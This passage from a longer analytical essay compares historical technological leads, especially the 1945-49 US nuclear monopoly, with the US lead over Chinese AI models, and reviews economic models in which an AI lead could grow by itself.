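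If the chance of recovery were the same every year, an average wait of 25 years would mean a 4 percent chance each year, and an average wait of 100 to 200 years would mean 0.5 to 1 percent. These rates apply only to losers that can recover at all, so a decision-maker needs to estimate both the chance that a defeat is permanent and the likely delay if it is not. Averaging Japan and Carthage into a single recovery time would hide the chance of permanent defeat, which matters most.

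The countries that recovered quickly also had unusual help. After the Second World War, the United States gave aid to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and bought their exports because it wanted strong allies against communism. Maddison adds that Japan could move an already educated workforce into peacetime industries. A country that lost an AI race to a hostile rival could not count on such help.

China's experience between 1950 and 1973 may be a closer comparison. The United States embargoed China for most of that period, and the Soviet Union did so from 1960. China's output still tripled between 1952 and 1978, but its share of world output barely moved until it opened to foreign trade, investment and technology. The embargoes were not the only reason it failed to catch up, because the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution also did enormous damage.

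All the countries that caught up had a surviving population, a government free to choose its own policies, and access to foreign techniques. A winner can sometimes take away any of these. Britain could not stop its techniques from spreading, and the United States chose not to stop Japan. Rome had the power and the will to prevent Carthage from recovering. After 1945 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, had to decide whether to use its own chance to keep a rival down.

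## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and dropped two more on Japan that August. It was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949. During those four years, some Americans wanted to use the monopoly to stop any other country from getting the bomb, but they did not succeed. Writers on AI disagree about whether the American lead was too weak to use or the government chose not to use it.

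### Few bombs, and few aircraft to carry them

The American arsenal was small and grew slowly at first. The table compares figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) | Total power in megatons (Department of Energy) |
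|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The two counts differ by a factor of two or three in some years, but in both the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948. Even these counts overstate how many bombs were ready to use. In the spring of 1947 the government probably had parts for about seven bombs, and it had not fully assembled any.

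Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the weapons. The air force had 46 of them at the end of the war, about 23 in working order at the end of 1946, and 32 at the start of 1948. The first intercontinental bomber, the B-36, arrived in 1948, but the air force did not fully deploy it until 1951.

By 1949 the United States could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but its own officers did not expect this to win a war. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the air force's plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days, if carried out, would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. It would also kill up to 2.7 million people, about a tenth of the population of those cities. The report predicted that the Soviet government would not surrender and that most Soviet people would become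 more willing to fight. This was a reasonable guess, since the Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering.

The bombing would not have stopped the Soviet army from advancing quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would have slowed it later. Planners thought the army might overrun most of Western Europe within about three months. Harmon and colleagues also assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, while the military chiefs were separately studying whether the bombers could get through.

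### When Americans expected the monopoly to end

According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, was convinced in June 1945 that the United States led the Soviet Union by three to ten years in the factories needed to make one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Later forecasts drew on much more research but were mostly less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates.

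| Date of estimate | Earliest possible Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last of these came out five days before the test. Some analysts were still repeating the 1953 date in September, three days before President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had a bomb, as Burr found in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

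The analysts' main mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich foreign ores and restricted exports of equipment, and prewar surveys showed little good ore in Soviet territory. But the Soviet Union had found usable deposits in the Urals by 1946 and was willing to process ore that was sometimes only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while American analysts counted ore as high-grade only at 50 percent.

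The analysts also discounted a good clue. In January 1947 an informant reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that Soviet plants could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts kept their estimate, arguing that the known ore reserves could not support a project of that size.

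They had also assumed that the Soviet Union would take as long to build a bomb as the United States had from the same stage. The Soviet project could draw on captured German scientists, spies inside the American project, and an official American account of the bomb that anyone could buy. The first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, according to the Lynceans, a technical discussion group. CIA analysts thought until at least 1950 that the spying had not helped. Soviet scientists also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had had to find out.

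Moscow also gave the project top priority, as the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) acknowledged eight weeks after the test. A RAND report quoted in TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project* suggested that Americans should perhaps have been surprised that the Russians took so long.

The forecasts mattered because officials used them to judge how long they could safely wait. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director told the president that a Soviet bomb was not even remotely possible before mid-1950. In the example of the canyon with a rival, an official who believed this would have put the chance of losing the monopoly by the end of 1949 at zero. The mistake may also have done some good, because an accurate forecast would have strengthened the case for attacking while there was still time. Better information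 would not necessarily have been safer, as in the game where news made both countries worse off.

### The case for preventive war

The argument for attacking the Soviet Union first rested on irreversibility. Once the Soviets could destroy American cities, the United States would live with that danger indefinitely and could never again prevent it so easily. The mathematician John von Neumann was among those who wanted to attack. The historian Gian Gentile found that the idea was widespread and influenced postwar planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first.

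The argument had practical weaknesses too. In 1946 and 1947, when the monopoly was most secure, the United States had almost nothing to attack with. By 1949 it had more, but an attack would probably have started a long war in which Soviet troops occupied the countries the United States wanted to protect. Waiting also looked fairly safe. The CIA's most consistent message in those years was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. This fits Tan's assumption that a nuclear state can expect to survive if it holds its fire.

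Some of the most outspoken calls for war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. TIME's *Background For War* reports that Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, wanted the country to consider a "war of aggression for peace", and that the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson for proposing to attack. Truman ended official discussion of the subject. Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, said that year that nobody had explained "how war prevents war" (quoted in johnw's *Project Solarium III*).

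It is hard to say how much the moral objection mattered by itself, because no president had to choose between his principles and an attack that his generals expected to succeed quickly.

### The Baruch Plan

The other proposal was to give up the monopoly in exchange for a guarantee that nobody would have the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the problem as preventing destructive uses and a dangerous arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy.

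*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a group of American officials and scientists wrote in 1946, proposed an international body that would own all the world's uranium, all the plants that could make bomb material, and any weapons. It would spread the plants among countries so that no one country had too many. A government could still seize the plants on its own territory, but everyone would see it happen and have time to respond. The group hoped this warning would remove the danger of a surprise attack.

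Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations that June. The original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added swift penalties for violators, which the Soviet Union could not veto.

Soviet diplomats objected to the inspections and demanded a rewrite of the plan, because their country would have had to admit foreign inspectors while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". The negotiations dragged on until the Soviet test made them pointless, and the UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has much weaker powers than the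 plan had proposed.

If the Baruch Plan had been adopted and then collapsed after ten years, American scientists could have rebuilt their bombs using what they already knew, while Soviet scientists would have had to finish learning how to make them. Signing would therefore have been harder to reverse for the Soviet Union than for the United States. The Soviet Union also risked little by refusing, because the United States had about ten bombs when Baruch presented the plan and could not have forced anyone to agree.

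Tan's proposed treaty for sharing the benefits of AGI faces the same difficulty, because a follower who expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept a share on the leader's terms. Signore Galilei, writing about superintelligence, concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be more realistic than a single powerful authority.

### How writers on AI use the case

Many writers take the monopoly as evidence that leads fade. In a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a skeptic of decisive strategic advantage argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence. The skeptic adds that, unless its advantage was immediately decisive, the United States might fail to keep its monopoly, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb". TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025) predicts that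 states will threaten to sabotage any rival close to dominance in AI, much as nuclear powers came to deter each other.

The history partly supports this reading. The United States tried secrecy, an embargo and a treaty, but a determined rival, the Soviet Union, still had its own bomb in four years. But it remained behind. In mid-1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions. The American lead in numbers lasted much longer than the monopoly. A similar gap could open in AI if two countries had equally good models but one had the computers to run far more copies.

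Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because the first few to get them worked to keep others out. The short American monopoly is therefore good evidence that a rich and determined rival can catch up, but not that other countries can.

Other writers think that the United States had a decisive lead and declined to use it. An article in Dialogue Review argues that the country could in theory have become an unchallengeable world government between 1945 and 1949 by building up its arsenal and then threatening to strike first. In the online discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one participant asks how much the United States lost by ignoring von Neumann's advice.

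For at least the first three years of its monopoly, the United States hardly had a decisive lead to use. The monopoly also did not make the Soviet Union obedient. It blockaded West Berlin in 1948, though it did not attack the aircraft that supplied the city, perhaps partly because it feared the bomb. The claim that the United States had a decisive lead is more plausible by 1949, because its growing arsenal might have won it a long war. But that war would have killed millions of Soviet people and probably led to the Soviet occupation of Western Europe.

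After losing its nuclear monopoly, the United States kept its independence and form of government and became far richer. It also had to live with the risk of nuclear war, and AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that the arms race after the monopoly brought the country closer to destruction. That risk was serious, and people who think the world was lucky to survive the Cold War may reasonably consider the loss greater.

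### What a permanent lead would have required

A longer monopoly would have helped the United States. If the Soviet bomb had arrived in mid-1953, as the CIA expected, the United States would have had about 1,170 weapons at the end of the year it lost its monopoly, instead of 170, with 17 times the explosive power. An attack on that scale might have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial country.

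Even then, the United States would have had to stop the survivors from rebuilding, either by occupying a vast country or by inspecting it indefinitely and bombing it again whenever a new plant appeared. Every later president would have had to be willing to do the same. To keep its monopoly, the United States would also have had to coerce allies such as Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb and which tested its own in 1952.

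Atomic bombs were of little use for most of the work of keeping a monopoly. They could not find hidden factories, and owning some did not help anyone design better ones. AI might help both to find rival projects and to design better AI. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a military advantage comparable perhaps only with that of nuclear weapons. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, describing the winner's monopoly as close to infinite. If an AI could locate a rival's project and disable it without killing anyone, a government could keep its lead with much less ruthlessness than Truman would have needed.

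An AI lead may be easier to steal than the American nuclear lead was. Soviet spies could pass on the design of a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to mine the uranium and build the reactors, which took years. Someone who copies a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it.

A government trying to judge how long its lead will last also has better information now than the United States had in 1948. The CIA had to infer Soviet progress from shipments of calcium, but anyone can test the models Chinese companies have released.

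## The lead of American over Chinese AI models since 2022

American companies have led in AI by a small margin since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The research group Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

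### Measuring the gap in months

A gap in months is the time since American companies first had a model as good as the best Chinese one today. It is hard to measure exactly because companies release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely get the same score, as the analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini, from the previous September, had scored 136.6, and its o1, from December, 142.7. R1 was therefore between one and four months behind. Analysts can narrow this range by fitting a trend line to each country's models.

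The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models using a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro a score of 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On that scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of solving. CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind.

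DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that are not public. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both scored at least 95 percent on high school mathematics contests, so those contests no longer distinguish them. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, since its parent agency aims to advance American leadership in AI, but it publishes its method.

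CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it matched an American model six months older overall, and one four months older on cyberattack tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, had found a similar lag the year before.

| Estimator | Date | Basis | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
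| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| METR | Mid-2025 | Length of software tasks that DeepSeek models could complete | About half a year |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks | About 6 months |

Epoch AI also reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

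Newspapers more often report the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures use different scales and give little indication of how far behind Chinese models are in time. Stanford's comes from ratings on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. At current ratings, a 2.7 percent gap means people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That could reflect a small difference in ability or a large one that voters can't see.

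The gap has not shrunk steadily. R1 was a few months behind in January 2025, but the leading Chinese models that autumn scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, below the 147 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April. Google's best model scored 154 in November. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. But seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

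All these estimates cover models that outsiders can test. A forum comment from 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap between public models at under two months, because the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April and slightly outscored an Anthropic model from February. But in February Anthropic was already using a much stronger model, Mythos, internally. With Mythos included, the comment put the gap at about six months.

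### The gap in computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider. The table compares some models' scores with Epoch AI's estimates of how many arithmetic operations companies used to train them.

| Model | Date | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, American) | July 2025 | 500 septillion | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, American) | August 2025 | 66 septillion | 150.0 |
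| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, Chinese) | September 2025 | 15 septillion | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, Chinese) | November 2025 | 4.2 septillion | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, Chinese) | January 2025 | 4.0 septillion | 139.3 |

(A septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Epoch AI is confident only of the R1 figure and calls the first three speculative.) Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, came out four months earlier and scored about two points higher. The index was rising by 14 points a year, so two points is about two months of progress. Together with the four months between releases, this means xAI's much larger training run gave it a lead of perhaps six months over Moonshot.

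These figures leave out the computing that companies use for experiments and for answering users. The United States had most of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, so American companies can run many more copies of a model. China's funding disadvantage is probably smaller than private investment figures suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites an estimate that the Chinese government spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States.

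### How DeepSeek caught up

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It did not publish its training method and hid most of the models' reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, matched much of the OpenAI models' ability with R1.

DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarding correct answers. Over many rounds, the model learned to reason for longer and to correct its own mistakes, because this earned more rewards. OpenAI had shown that such training was worth trying, much as the American bomb had shown Soviet scientists that an atomic bomb would work.

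Training R1 also took less than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier, yet R1 scored almost 14 points higher on the index. It needed less computing partly because only a small part of its network is active for each word it processes.

DeepSeek published its R1 model and its method, so other companies could build on them. They could also train smaller models on R1's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not done so deliberately, although its training text from the web probably included some of those models' answers.

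Most Chinese laboratories now publish their models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. An advance at one Chinese company can therefore reach the others quickly, though American companies can use it too.

Followers can also hire people who know how the leader works, but China increasingly has top researchers of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones. If the past decade's trend continues, researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028.

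### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's web page building tests. In Arena's broader ranking, it also placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, which cost more (Kimi K3 was 40 percent cheaper). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six- to eight-month lag no longer held (reported in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*).

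A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a less flattering result. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In a test based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models took full control an average of 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier and completed 11 steps of the network attack. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a LessWrong post, judged that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

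Analysts disagree about how much Moonshot relied on distilling American models to build Kimi K3. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese companies advance only through distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weak cyber results. This is plausible because American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which would leave Moonshot few answers to copy. If distillation matters a lot, American companies could slow Chinese companies by restricting access to American models.

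### What chip export controls have achieved

The United States also tries to preserve its lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The following month the government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell there, and the government restricted those too in October 2023.

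President Trump's policy has been less consistent. In April 2025 his administration blocked the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it reversed the decision. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The most advanced chips remained off limits, and Beijing has sometimes discouraged its own companies from buying the chips that the US allows. In late November 2026 Ahmed still listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the main pressures on Chinese developers.

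DeepSeek's R1 is weak evidence that the chip export controls failed, though it is often cited as proof. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023, so the controls had barely begun to affect the company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

GLM-5.2 is better evidence that Chinese companies can work around the controls. The US government had put its developer, Z.ai, on a trade blacklist, but the model runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to James (2026), *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The controls may matter more for larger models. The LessWrong post on Kimi K3 argues that a model as large as Anthropic's Mythos probably needs bigger groups of closely linked chips, or a newer kind of memory, than Chinese companies now use.

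The controls have probably helped keep the computing gap wide, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from staying within a year of the frontier. Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. With more chips, it might have caught up completely, or it might have felt less pressure to become efficient and build its own chips.

### Does the lead last?

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that any month gained by moving faster is worth more to national security than the safety a country would gain from regulating AI. In 2025, for example, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that the belief makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down a great deal,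 and racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall. He rejects all three, the first because performance gaps close within months.

The record partly supports this. Chinese companies have matched each American advance in about seven months on average, so no single advance has given the United States a lasting advantage. But American companies have kept making new ones and have stayed ahead for almost four years. The percentage that Abiri cites has also stopped falling. It was about 2 percent in early 2025 and 2.7 percent in Stanford's next report.

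A steady lead of seven months may even strengthen his case for regulation. The United States could spend a few of those months on extra safety testing and still be ahead. Its lead might shrink by less than the time spent testing, since Chinese companies learn partly from American releases and would have less to copy.

How much a month's lead matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 3.5 points at the old rate and means about 8 at the new one. If AI systems took over most AI research and made progress five times faster, the same lag would mean a gap of about 41 points, so a follower could fall much further behind in ability without falling further behind in time.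 For comparison, 26 points separate GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

Automated research could also make it harder to catch up. A leader that kept its best models for its own research would give followers nothing to distill and fewer results to study. Human researchers, of whom China has many, would matter less. The number of AI researchers a country could run would depend on its chips, where the American advantage is greatest. But spies could still steal a finished model.

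The record since 2022 is good evidence that a rich country with many researchers can stay within about a year of the leader while people do much of the research and followers can see most of what leaders have built. It does not show how long a country takes to recover after losing the lead, because the United States has never lost it. If it did, the United States would still have far more computing power than China has had as a follower, and might catch up faster. That advantage would matter less if the new leader's AI were already improving itself, and economists have begun to model how quickly such a lead could grow.

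## Models in which an AI lead grows by itself

Followers usually catch up because copying is easier than inventing. Some economists and AI researchers think that advanced AI could reverse this, so that the lead grows every year. At the extreme, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for the ability to dominate the world completely. A country could have such an advantage and never use it. The advantage depends on how strong the rivals are, so an AI that could overpower a world still using today's models might fail against a country whose AI was six months behind.

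### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In August 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked whether the country that led in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by outgrowing the others until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output.

Economies have mostly grown exponentially in recent history. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so a bigger country would grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with an equation:

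Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the initial size of the economy, and t is the number of years since the start. At any moment, the economy's yearly growth rate is k times its current size. The table compares two countries, one of which starts twice as large as the other, with k set at 0.02 for illustration.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
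| 40 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

The larger country's growth rate rises from 2 percent a year to 20 percent by year 45, while the smaller country's rises from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it can only describe the period before growth runs into physical limits. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

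The smaller country reaches the larger country's starting size in year 50 and would always be 50 years behind. But, as with the lag between AI models, the same delay means a wider gap in size when growth is faster. In a similar example from Davidson, one country's economy is 50 percent larger than another's and both grow at 3 percent a year, so the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both economies later doubled every two years, those 14 years would amount to seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large.

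This simple version leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely benefit from each other's growth, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow without trading, the other countries could trade among themselves, and their bloc, with three-quarters of world output, would outgrow it. One country can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of the world's output.

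Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point after developing AGI. He calculates that an eightfold rise, his figure for Britain in the Industrial Revolution, would give the United States about 70 percent. A threefold rise, like Britain's between 1700 and 1870, would give it only about half, which is barely enough. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half.

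However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what those suppliers know. Davidson supposes that a sudden break would cut everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms of trade.

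This reply works only if the damage is equal. The country that leaves loses all its trading partners, while each of the others loses only one. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and falls to a third of its former size, while the others fall to two-thirds of theirs. The leader would then have about 43 percent of the remaining output, and the rest of the world would outgrow it.

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can take apart its robots, train their own models on its models' answers, or hire spies. He notes that OpenAI made its reasoning models much easier to reproduce just by announcing them with a graph of their performance.

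Trade would also spread the technology. A country with AGI would have plenty of mental labor, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers would be elsewhere. Its companies would make the most money by combining their AI with those foreign resources. For example, an American AI might show German workers how to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American companies lead in AI.

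To outgrow the world, the leading country's government would have to stop its companies from making many profitable sales. This would make the country poorer at first, and American companies compete too fiercely to hold back voluntarily. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely if the United States and its allies extended today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it.

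After a bloc outgrew its rivals, some of its members could do the same to the others. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could prevent this within an alliance, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

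### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson's equation assumes that a bigger economy grows faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026), an economist at RAND, examines when a lead would grow and when it would shrink. Sytsma uses the title phrase for a lead that grows by itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in the time that matters. This advantage is economic, and a country could have it without being able to conquer anyone. The American economy is already many times larger than Russia's, but the United States cannot dominate Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons.

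Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in chips, data centers and energy. As long as the leader has enough hardware to run all the AI it wants to use, two equations describe how the technology and deployment gaps change once its initial advantages have faded:

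yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The letters are simpler than Sytsma's. If followers copy faster than the leader pulls ahead, a is negative. At −0.14, the technology gap would halve about every five years if nothing else affected it. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, a is positive and the gap grows by itself, which is often called an intelligence explosion. The size of b depends on how much the leader learns by using its AI, and the size of c on how strongly better AI encourages people to use more of it. The value of d is always negative because followers gradually adopt AI too.

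The gaps widen if b × c is greater than a × d. If a and d are both −0.2 and b and c are both 0.1, a technology gap of 1 would support a deployment gap of 0.5, because the technology gap would add 0.1 a year to the deployment gap and a fifth of the deployment gap, also 0.1, would fade. What the leader learns from that extra deployment would add 0.05 a year to the technology gap, but copying would remove 0.2, so the technology gap would shrink. If b and c are both 0.9, the same technology gap would support a deployment gap of 4.5. Learning would then add about 4 a year to the technology gap, and copying would still remove only 0.2. A lead can therefore grow even if rivals copy quickly, provided that the leader learns enough from using its AI.

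A shortage of chips or power can slow this cycle, because the leader cannot use more AI than its hardware can run. But the leader can spend its extra income on hardware, use more AI, learn more and earn still more. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. The strength of this effect depends on how much of its income the leader spends on AI infrastructure. Sytsma considered spending from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year, and the upper end is comparable to wartime mobilization.

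### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Half the runs assumed that investment responds quickly to new technology, and half that it responds slowly.

The two blocs moved back towards equality in 21 percent of the runs. In 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. To do that, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's annual output each year.

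In the remaining 28 percent of runs, the gap was growing but had not reached 100-fold. The leader in these runs was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A growing lead is not always alarming, so a government also has to know how fast it is growing.

A longer initial advantage made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. With quick investment, the leader became 100 times richer in 46 percent of runs after a three-month advantage and in 62 percent after a 24-month one. With slow investment, the figures were 39 and 58 percent.

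Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had self-accelerating AI progress, meaning that a was positive. Another 80 runs, or 4 percent, reached it through the hardware moat, and only two purely by learning from deployment. In a summary of the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma says the gap typically took about 10 years to reach 100-fold with self-accelerating AI progress and about 14.5 years without it.

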